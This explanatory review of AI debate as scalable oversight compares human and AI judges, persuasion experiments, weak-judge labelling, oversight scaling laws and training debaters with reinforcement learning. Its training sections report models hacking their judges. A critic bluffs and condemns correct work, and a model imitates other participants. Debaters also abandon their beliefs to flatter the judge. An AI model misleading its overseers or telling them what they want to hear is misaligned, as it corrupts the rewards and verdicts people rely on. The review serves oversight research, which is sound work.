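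The judges' confidence could help developers decide which verdicts to trust. People who had read a debate gave correct verdicts 61.3% of the time. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with at least 75% confidence, accuracy rose to 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85% added only one more percentage point and left just over a quarter of the verdicts.

### Changing a wrong answer and keeping a right one

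The two studies used different models, subjects and judges, but the judges changed their minds in a similar pattern:

| Study | Format | Wrong judges who became right | Right judges who became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | Debate | 45% | 15% |
| COVID-19 claims | Consultancy | 46% | 31% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 35% | 11% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 41% | 44% |

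Debate was no better than consultancy at correcting judges' wrong answers, but it led fewer judges to abandon right ones. This makes sense because an opponent makes it harder to persuade judges of either the truth or a falsehood. In the COVID-19 study, a consultant arguing for the truth persuaded 75% of the judges who had started out wrong, compared with 45% for an honest debater facing an opponent. But a consultant arguing for a falsehood persuaded 51% of the judges who had started out right, compared with 15% for a dishonest debater.

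The 2018 worry was therefore partly justified. Most judges who started with the wrong answer kept it, so the dishonest debater won most debates in front of them. If nearly all judges shared a false belief on some subject, training would reward debaters for repeating it. At the rates Carro and colleagues found, honest debaters would win most debates as long as fewer than about 73% of judges started with the wrong answer. At the rates in the COVID-19 study, the limit would be about 87%. Both limits would be lower if widespread misconceptions were harder to correct than the mistakes in these experiments, as they may be.

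### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Carro and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI judges, most of them weaker than the debaters. Without any assigned belief, six of the eight models scored as follows:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
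| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain in accuracy for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open-weight model, were statistically reliable. The other two small models also became less accurate. The larger models could already answer most of the questions correctly, probably because the answers were in their training data, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy.

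The researchers gave AI judges false beliefs by writing them into the models' instructions. After debates, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, but GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.1% to 8.1%.

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate corrects people but not weaker models. The evidence about people is more convincing, because a mistaken person lacks a fact that the debate can supply, while a model assigned a false belief may already know the fact and be acting out the belief. The researchers instructed the models to respond authentically from the assigned perspective, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have given more weight to the first instruction.

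### Panels of judges

The majority vote that Irving and colleagues suggested works well if judges make different mistakes. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote among three judges is right 65% of the time, among seven 71%, and among 101 about 98%.

But judges might also be right 60% of the time because they all know the answer to 60% of the questions and share the same misconception about the rest. A panel of any size is then right 60% of the time, because extra members repeat the same mistakes. Voting can even lower accuracy. On a question where each judge independently has a 40% chance of being right, a majority vote is right 35% of the time with three judges and 29% with seven.

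After the experiment, Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each judge's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Weighted voting's 65.3% was the highest overall accuracy of any format with human judges, but much of the improvement came from the debates. In the conditions that supplied the groups, individual judges were right about 48% of the time before the debate and 59% after it. Voting made their initial answers somewhat less accurate and their final answers somewhat more accurate, as expected from the arithmetic of majority voting.

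Discussing the debate afterward did little to improve human judges' accuracy. Some judges talked in small groups for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. The accuracy of judges who discussed the debate with two AI models rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be due to chance.

Among AI judges, the makeup of the panel mattered more than its size. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some assigned a true belief and others a false one, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% during discussion. In panels of seven drawn from five different models, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Judges tended to give in to the majority. Those with a true belief gave in more often than those with a false one in panels of identical copies, but less often in mixed panels. The researchers also gave the mixed panels varied personas, so the benefit may not come from the different models.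 They didn't test voting in mixed panels.

For human judges, this suggests recruiting people with different background beliefs, not just more people. This diversity won't help with a misconception that nearly everyone holds.

### Persuasion without an opponent

Belief bias implies that judges are too hard to persuade, but two recent sets of experiments suggest that a single AI can persuade people too easily.

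In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British policy proposals in a text chat with either an AI model or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the issues and prepared in advance. The debaters shifted people's agreement with a proposal by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something else. AI models shifted it by 4.6 points more. The debaters then spent about eight hours practicing with the AI that had beaten them and studying its replies, but still trailed it by 4.1 points.

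The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. People seemed largely unable to tell accurate claims from false ones, because their sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false. These findings are only correlations, and the limit slowed the AI down as well as shortening its replies. The experiment therefore shows that the AI's lead depended on how much it could write and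 how fast, but it's less certain that the factual claims persuaded people.

Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters less for debate, where the judge decides immediately.

Policy proposals have no correct answer to check against, so these experiments can't show whether it is easier to persuade people of the truth. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions with correct answers, about physics, probability, logic and facts. In one experiment, an AI argued against the correct answer each participant had been most confident in (95% on average). After a chat of up to five minutes, 42% of participants accepted the wrong answer. A one-line message stating the same wrong answer persuaded only 17%.

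Participants learned to distrust an unreliable AI adviser only if someone told them the correct answers along the way. An AI that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row persuaded 21% of the participants who got this feedback and 48% of those who didn't. Debate is meant for questions where nobody can give this feedback.

Being right gave the AI only a modest advantage. In the last experiment, it persuaded 78% of participants when it defended the correct answer and 63% when it defended the wrong one, a gap just short of statistical significance. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time when they were right and 33% when they were wrong. In two earlier experiments, being right gave the AI no advantage on the questions participants were least confident about. Jones and colleagues suggest that people who know little about a question have nothing to check a false argument against.

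### What changes when both sides can argue

Neither set of experiments included an opponent, so a lone liar's high success rate doesn't mean that liars would win debates. If the debaters are copies of one model with the same word limit, neither can win by writing more or faster. The outcome then depends on how much of an advantage being right gives, as it did in the self-play debates run by Khan and colleagues. The results from Jones and colleagues suggest that this advantage may not be large, especially on questions the judge knows nothing about.

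Their figures don't account for rebuttal, though. An honest debater can tell the judge which of the liar's claims are false and why. In the COVID-19 study, judges were much less likely to abandon a right answer when an opponent was present.

A dishonest debater can invent several claims in the space an equally capable honest debater needs to refute one. This gives the dishonest debater an advantage if judges are impressed by the number of claims and can't tell which are accurate. Under the one-flaw rule, the honest debater has to refute only one of the claims, but this protects the judge only if they follow the rule. A strict word limit also helps by capping the number of claims.

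Given these results, a human expert defending the truth against a dishonest AI in an unrestricted text debate would probably start at a disadvantage. The original proposal avoids this mismatch by having the AI debate a copy of itself.

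## Does debate help when the judge is a weaker AI?

Many debate experiments use an AI model as the judge because human verdicts are slow and expensive to collect. Kenton and colleagues ran language models about five million times for their 2024 comparison of debate with other methods, a scale human judges couldn't have matched. Researchers usually choose a judge weaker than the debaters, so that the gap between the models can represent the gap between people and a more capable AI. They can adjust this gap by swapping models. The results also matter because developers who use reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) already let one model score another.

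An AI judge is an imperfect substitute for a person. Developers mostly train models to answer questions directly, and Kenton and colleagues suspect that models are not used to weighing two opposing arguments. In the 2024 experiments, AI judges often favored an answer because of its position (first or second), and did so more in debates than in other formats. Gemini judges also rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because models prefer text from their own family. In the 2026 experiments on false beliefs, debate corrected some people, but most AI judges kept the false beliefs that their instructions had given them.

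The debaters' honesty training may also distort the results by handicapping whichever debater has to defend a wrong answer. Debate would then look more effective in experiments than it would be with debaters that will say anything to win.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Before 2024, most experiments with AI debaters used the hidden science fiction stories, where the judge lacks information rather than ability. Kenton and colleagues wanted to test other kinds of gap, so they took 128 two-choice questions from each of nine collections:

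- In three collections, only the debaters could read a relevant text. The texts were the science fiction stories, Wikipedia articles, and experts' explanations of very hard science problems.
- In five, the judge and the debaters had the same information. The subjects were school mathematics, logic puzzles, common misconceptions, general academic knowledge, and the same hard science problems without the explanations.
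- In one, everyone saw college-level questions that included images.

Two copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, debated for three rounds. The judge was either the same model or one of three weaker ones. The researchers compared debate with consultancy and with letting the judge answer alone.

Debate beat consultancy on all three kinds of task. The harder comparison, with a judge working alone, was less favorable:

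| Judge | Debaters had a hidden text | Everyone had the same information |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No improvement | Debate was worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Debate was better | Debate was better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Debate was better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Debate was better | Debate was worse |

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images, and debate made no significant difference there.

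Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma, the weakest judge, couldn't make much use of a debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro could gain little from debate when the judge and debaters had the same information, because the debaters were copies of it. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro therefore give the best evidence of how debate might work as oversight, and they gained little or nothing unless the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Even then, every judge did better when it could read the text itself.

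To find out why debates failed, the researchers read 24 in which the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about logic puzzles, which give a list of facts and ask what follows from them. The judge made a logical error in 11 of these, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12 were about common misconceptions. In half of these, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing an interpretation that suited its answer.

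The failures on logic puzzles are a problem for the theory of debate, which assumes that a judge can recognize a flaw once someone points it out. Asking the judge to reason step by step before deciding didn't help and sometimes made it less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suggest that weak judges then relied on their own reasoning and disregarded the better reasoning in the debate.

Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference either. This is mildly discouraging, because the theory relies on debaters narrowing their disagreement over many rounds. But nobody had trained these debaters to do that, and many of the questions may have been too simple to need it.

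### When the model defends its own answer

In practice, a model would usually defend the answer it picks as correct. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at the sessions in which the model was assigned that answer. The model's choice was correct on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of those where everyone had the same information, and 71% of those with images.

Judges accepted an unopposed model's answer about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent led them to reject many more of the wrong answers, but also somewhat more of the right ones. On the hidden-text questions, judges were more accurate overall without the opponent, because the model was usually right and they usually agreed with it.

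Overall accuracy can be misleading if the verdicts are going to serve as rewards. Suppose that a model answers 88% of questions correctly. Without an opponent, the judge accepts 95% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. With an opponent, the judge accepts 85% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones:

| | Judge's accuracy | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
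| Without an opponent | 84% | 12% |
| With an opponent | 81% | 7% |

The judge is slightly less accurate when the model faces an opponent, but it rewards fewer wrong answers. Without an opponent, the judge's verdicts give almost no information about which answers are wrong, so training on them would reinforce the answers the model already gives, right or wrong.

### Debate as a source of reward labels

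In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested whether debate helps a weak judge label a stronger model's answers as right or wrong. One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. Another copy, the critic, was free to agree or disagree. The judge could see the problem and the solution, so the debaters had no hidden evidence. The baseline, open consultancy, had no critic.

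The researchers chose problems whose answers a computer could check: 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out the rule behind a few colored grids and applies it to a new one.

They scored the judges by macro-F1 because plain accuracy can hide a judge's tendency to approve everything. For wrong answers, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that are correct, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). The judge gets a second F1 score, calculated the same way, for right answers, and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

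Suppose that 80 out of 100 answers are right. One judge approves all 100. Another rejects ten of the wrong answers and, by mistake, ten of the right ones:

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 for right answers | F1 for wrong answers | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 80% | 89% | 0% | 44% |
| Rejects ten wrong and ten right | 80% | 88% | 50% | 69% |

Both judges are right 80% of the time, but only the second can tell a model anything about its mistakes.

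Debate raised macro-F1 substantially for three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two:

| Debater | Judge | Problems | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grids | 61% | 29% | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Grids | 63% | 13% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 74% | 65% | +14.0 points |
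| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 68% | 59% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65% | 52% | −0.2 points |

The gain for the larger Qwen models fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The original instructions encouraged skepticism, which led the judge to reject many correct solutions in consultancy and lowered the baseline. The smaller figure is probably the better estimate.

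In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. This improvement matters most for training because approving a wrong answer rewards a mistake.

### A better critic and a judge that checks

In all five pairs, the debater was better at classifying solutions as right or wrong than at solving the problems. This is the obvious explanation for these gains, but it can't explain why debate helped only three of the pairs.

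In the three successful pairs, the critic classified solutions better than the judge could alone, and the judge did about as well as the critic after reading the critic's opening statement. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening.

The judges also had to check what the critic said. Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts to see whether a judge had worked through the problem itself or had only summarized the arguments. In the successful pairs, judges worked through the problem in at least 88% of their correct verdicts, both in consultancy and in full debate. That share fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate for gpt-oss-20B, and from 67% to 53% for Qwen3-4B. With a critic present, these two judges tended to report and weigh the criticism when they could have tested it.

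Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe an example of each outcome in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a shorter account of the same experiments. In one problem, the program had to build a tree, or branching network, with n nodes and a given total of subtree sizes. The proposer's program rejected totals smaller than n, but the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and approved the program. When a critic was present, it pointed out the correct minimum and suggested testing three nodes with a total of 3. The judge worked out that the total had to be at least 5, saw that the program would accept an impossible request, and rejected the program.

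In the other example, the proposer's program failed only when the input was zero, and the critic said so. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, though the program had no such rule. It then confidently dismissed the correct objection.

Both conditions held in the three successful pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiments can't show whether one condition is enough by itself. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule. The judges that failed to check were also the least capable, so both conditions may partly reflect general ability.

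The critics were also free to agree with the proposer, and nobody told them to mislead. If the critic is trustworthy, a judge that performs about as well as the critic adds little, because developers could use the critic's labels directly. The judge's checking would be most valuable against a dishonest critic, but the study didn't test this.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Judges who saw only that statement and the proposer's solution gave the same verdict as after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time in the successful pairs. This agrees with the 2024 finding about the number of rounds. For checking answers of this kind, one independent criticism is nearly as good as a debate and takes less compute.

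### What happens as the debaters outgrow the judge

The programming and grid experiments didn't systematically vary the gap in ability between debater and judge. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate what happens as that gap grows. They used the Elo system to give each model one rating as an overseer and another as the system being overseen. If the overseer's rating is E<sub>G</sub> and the other system's is E<sub>H</sub>, the chance that oversight succeeds is

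1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>)

Equal ratings give a 50% chance.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' replies. They assumed that a model's skill at a game stays flat until it can play at all, then rises in a straight line as its general ability increases, and levels off when there is nothing left to learn, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw however intelligent they are.

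In debate, the overseer was the judge, and oversight succeeded if the judge picked the correct answer. More capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions. More capable debaters were neither easier nor harder to judge. Engels and colleagues had expected this because the debaters argue against each other. On the fourth set, questions about Wikipedia articles, neither the judge's ability nor the debaters' made much difference. Each set had only 20 questions.

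Debate looked better in this respect than a game in which one model hid a malicious flaw in a program and another tried to find it. In that game, the models hiding flaws improved faster than the models looking for them as their general ability rose.

Engels and colleagues used the fitted lines to predict the success of "nested" oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Three steps that each work 80% of the time succeed together only 51% of the time. The researchers chose the number of steps that gave the best overall chance. For a total gap of 400 Arena points, at which people would prefer the weaker model's reply only about one time in eleven, they predicted these success rates:

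| Game | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which five players try to identify a secret killer | 13.5% |
| Finding a malicious flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate's lead over the other games is misleading because a judge who guesses at random is right in half of all debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. A 51.7% success rate therefore means the judge has learned almost nothing. As the gap grows, the predicted rate for debate levels off at about 50%.

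These numbers are extrapolations. The strongest and weakest models in the study were only 274 Arena points apart, so nobody observed a 400-point gap. The prediction also assumes the steps in a chain are independent and that debaters never cooperate to deceive the judge. The measured trends are more reliable, and they suggest that the success of debate depends more on improving the judge than on restraining the debaters.

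Kenton and colleagues varied the debaters and kept the judge the same. Stronger debaters made the judge a little more accurate when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but had no clear effect when everyone had the same information. All five debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer. Unlike in Khan and colleagues' story debates, this advantage didn't clearly grow with the debaters' skill.

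### Do models argue better for what they believe?

A debater may sincerely believe a wrong answer, so an advantage for correct answers isn't quite the same as an advantage for honesty. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* by using questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas.

In one study, researchers asked four models about 300 dilemmas and controversies, five times each, and treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They dropped every question where rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145. The models then debated each other before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sometimes defending their own view and sometimes the opposite one.

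All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. This supports the idea that lying is a handicap, but the judge's own opinions could also explain it. In about 85% of its verdicts on debates, the judge favored the same side of a question whoever was arguing for it. If the debaters and the judge share many moral opinions, as models with similar training might, a debater arguing for its own belief is usually also arguing for the judge's.

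Other results from the same experiments count against the idea. GPT-5 compared individual arguments without knowing which model wrote them or what that model believed. It rated arguments that contradicted the writing model's own belief as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to contain more evidence and to attack the other side more. Carro and colleagues point out that lying takes people more effort and often produces more elaborate stories, but they don't know whether this applies to AI models.

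Before some debates, the researchers let a model choose its side and described the judge as likely to disagree with it. The model often abandoned its own belief and chose the judge's side, which it rarely did without a description of the judge. Training that rewards persuasion could strengthen this tendency to tell judges what they want to hear.

When the debaters took turns, the second speaker also won significantly more than half the time in all but one of the pairings between models. Kenton and colleagues had found no significant difference between taking turns and speaking simultaneously, but their questions had correct answers. The last word may have more influence on a judge that can't check who is right.

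### When to expect a benefit

Debate is most likely to help an AI judge when the dispute comes down to something the judge can check, such as a quotation or an input that makes a program fail. The check must also be relevant to the verdict. In pilot debates about olympiad mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached correct final answers through nonsensical steps, so a critic who correctly identified a bad step hadn't shown that the answer was wrong. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) reported in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* that debate was little or no better than a lone judge at spotting sabotaged AI safety research.

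The gap between the models also has to be the right size. If the critic is no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, the judge gains nothing from it. If the judge is too weak, it can't test what the critic says. General ability only roughly predicts where these limits lie, because a judge can often confirm a specific mistake in an answer it could never have produced. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 13% of the grid puzzles, yet it gained as much from debate as Qwen3.5-35B, which could solve 65% of its programming problems.

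Elasky and colleagues recommend testing both conditions before using debate to label answers. Developers would compare the critic's classifications with the judge's on a small sample of problems with known answers, and read some transcripts to see whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Developers may not have known answers for the problems where they most need debate. They would then have to run the test on easier problems and assume that the critic and the judge behave the same way on harder ones.

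## Does training models to win debates make them more truthful?

Nearly all the AI debaters described so far were language models that researchers had prompted to debate, but the case for debate depends on what happens when developers repeatedly reward a model for winning. A prompted model may argue honestly because of its earlier training, whereas training a model to win gives it a new incentive to search for the judge's weaknesses.

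As in the 2018 proposal, Kenton and colleagues would use only Alice's first answer after training, so the most important measure is how often that answer is correct. But a model may give more correct answers because it has become better at mathematics, not because it has become more honest. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) would have preferred to measure honesty, but they measured correctness because it was easier to define.

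### One training step

In the mathematics experiments, the same model writes Alice's solution and Bob's critique, and a weaker model's verdict determines their rewards. Alice and Bob debate each problem several times. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts whose reward was above the average for that role, and less likely to produce those whose reward was below it.

Suppose Alice makes four attempts at a problem, which earn rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average is 0.5, so training favors the first attempt and discourages the last. Nobody checks whether the first attempt was correct, so if it won by misleading the judge, training reinforces misleading arguments too.

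At each training step, Wells and colleagues ran eight debates on each of 64 problems, or 512 debates, for about $2.50. A run of 100 steps cost about $250, which helps explain why so few researchers have trained debaters with large models.

### Early training on hidden stories

Ansh Radhakrishnan's *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an early attempt at the AI company Anthropic to train models to win debates. According to Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), it didn't significantly improve judge accuracy. Their own study, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, was the first to show that such training could.

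Arnesen and colleagues trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters to debate questions about the hidden stories used in earlier experiments. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo they trained on human verdicts. At each turn, the debater wrote two versions of its speech, and the researchers played out the debate from both. Suppose one opening speech leads to debates that leave the judge 80% and 60% confident in the debater's answer, while the other leads to 50% and 40%. The averages are 70% and 45%, so training makes the model more likely to give the first speech.

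The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. When two copies of the trained model debated, the judge was about four percentage points more accurate than before, though the training had not rewarded debaters for helping the judge.

By contrast, training consultants made them more persuasive without making the judge more accurate. They won over the judge about half the time, up from 36%. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves. The debaters' skills also carried over better to a judge they had not trained with. Across versions of the model, the correlation between win rates with the two judges was 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants.

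Rebuttals added little to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after hearing two consultants who did not respond to each other. One-turn debates also worked as well as two-turn ones. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an opponent helps during training because an unsupported argument looks weaker beside a well-supported one.

The study leaves open whether debate teaches a model to choose true answers, because the researchers assigned the answers it had to defend. Half the time the assigned answer was false, so the model learned to argue for both sides.

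### Learning mathematics from a weaker judge

Wells and colleagues let Alice choose her own answer. Their debater was a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and their main judge was a Llama model with 8 billion. The problems came from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. In the shorter version, Bob criticized Alice's solution and the judge decided. In the longer version, Alice replied to the criticism and Bob responded before the judge decided.

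For comparison, the researchers trained one model on known answers and another on the judge's verdicts without a critic. Alice's accuracy on new problems rose under all four methods. With the weaker judge, both kinds of debate did better than training on the judge's verdicts alone and worse than training on known answers. When the judge was as strong as the debaters, the methods gave similar results, because that judge could already almost perfectly tell right answers from wrong ones.

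But the weaker judge's verdicts got sharply worse after about 50 steps of the longer debate. Bob had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The same trend appeared more slowly with the stronger judge.

Alice still improved, which can happen even when the judge rejects most correct answers. If the judge accepts 10% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones, for example, Alice loses nearly every debate, but correct answers still earn five times as much reward on average, so training continues to favor them. A biased judge can therefore provide a useful training signal as long as it accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones.

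Wells and colleagues blame Bob's behavior on the rules, which gave him the last word and rewarded him only when the judge rejected Alice's answer. Unlike the debaters in the 2018 game, he couldn't choose his answer, so if Alice was right, he could win only by misleading the judge. The researchers suggest penalizing Bob when Alice can show that his criticism is baseless, or having both debaters make their final statements at the same time.

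The gain in accuracy is weak evidence for debate. It comes from a single run of each method, and the researchers put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the baseline. They also limited each piece of writing to 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which Kenton and colleagues think was necessary because the model could already solve most of the problems. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to work within that limit.

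### Debate compared with ordinary AI feedback

Kenton and colleagues used stronger models and harder problems, similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition. The debater was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that could initially solve slightly fewer of the problems than its judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about two-thirds of them, and the debater soon overtook it. The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on problems that weren't used in training:

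| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading Bob's critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate scored 74.7, closing about 45% of the gap between the judge alone (72.6) and known answers (77.3). This percentage is uncertain because it depends on a single run with known answers. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.9% chance that debate's peak was really higher than the peak with the judge alone, but they say this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

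Alice's accuracy stayed close to its peak as training continued with Bob, but declined without him. This is more important than the two-point gain because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The judge's verdicts help explain the difference. Kenton and colleagues measured their quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the judge accepts a right answers and b wrong ones, and rejects c right answers and d wrong ones, then

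MCC = (ad − bc) ÷ √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

Suppose that Alice gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, both early and late in training, but learns to persuade the judge:

| Stage | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Alice's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Late | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 0.96 | 0.20 |

Her reward rises by a third although her answers are no better, and the judge's verdicts are much less informative about which answers are right. The real experiment followed this pattern when Alice had no opponent. With Bob present, the MCC stayed stable for much longer.

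Transcripts show that the unopposed model learned to rely on authoritative language and on text that imitated other participants in the process. About 90% of its answers contained such imitation by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice didn't develop either habit when she faced Bob, though she still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

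Making the judge's task easier in other ways didn't work as well. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, Alice learned to exploit the judge even faster. When she had to write her solution in short numbered steps, her accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

### What the critic learned

Most of the evidence that training makes a model more truthful concerns Alice, whereas Bob became less honest. His usual instructions were to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training, but later he rarely conceded. He found real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. Instructions to argue against Alice led to the same behavior, so the reward had overridden the instructions.

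Kenton and colleagues accept in principle that Bob should criticize Alice's answer as strongly as possible even when it is correct, because the answer should survive the toughest criticism available. They compare him to a defense attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. In practice, Bob relied too much on emphasis and exaggeration. In early experiments without a word limit, his critiques grew longer, he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also restrict honest criticism, so a subtle error might go unpunished because Bob has no room to explain it. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will exploit current judges unless the rules restrain them.

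The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Judging alone, it soon became unreliable. Bob's critique slowed the decline, and letting Alice reply slowed it further. With rebuttals, Alice became nearly as accurate when trained by the weakened judge as she did when trained by the normal judge without them. Rebuttals brought no benefit with the normal judge, whose verdicts were already reliable.

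This is rare evidence from training that a longer exchange can make up for a weaker judge, but the debates were poor. Bob often bluffed, misquoting Alice or accusing her of misreading the problem, and Alice replied with accusations of her own. The judge's verdicts still improved, perhaps because the rebuttal drew its attention back to the mathematics.

In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. She did at first, but after training she ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, both with and without Bob. Apparently, solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. When the researchers also told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, the judge's verdicts got worse, but Alice's peak accuracy stayed about the same. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because an instruction to mislead is probably easier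 to override than a tendency the model has learned.

### Is a trained critic necessary?

Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that a critic that didn't learn alongside Alice gave results no better than the judge alone. But Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, found that a critic helped whether or not they optimized it.

Instead of training models, Gould and colleagues calculated what would happen if each side chose the best of several samples, which takes less compute. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, and a weaker model acted as judge and scored every combination. On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy. When a critic was added, the same selection raised accuracy, but choosing the most damaging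 critiques made no measurable difference. Rebuttals helped on programming problems and grid puzzles but did harm on formal mathematical proofs.

If an untrained critic is enough, much of the benefit of debate comes from having any second opinion, and the zero-sum contest matters less than the theory suggests. But the evidence for this is limited. The main experiment used 28 questions, and the researchers couldn't rule out small benefits from training the critic. Their method also can't find arguments that the original model would almost never produce. And because it chooses the best samples separately for each question, Alice never learns a trick that works on all of them. A trained critic may become useful only once Alice has learned such tricks.

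Another possibility is to train the critic but reward it for accuracy. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek did this while training a model to write mathematical proofs. A second model, the verifier, listed the flaws in each proof and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers rewarded the verifier for matching human experts' scores. But it could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws, so they trained another model to check whether the flaws were real and justified the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by this checker's rating.

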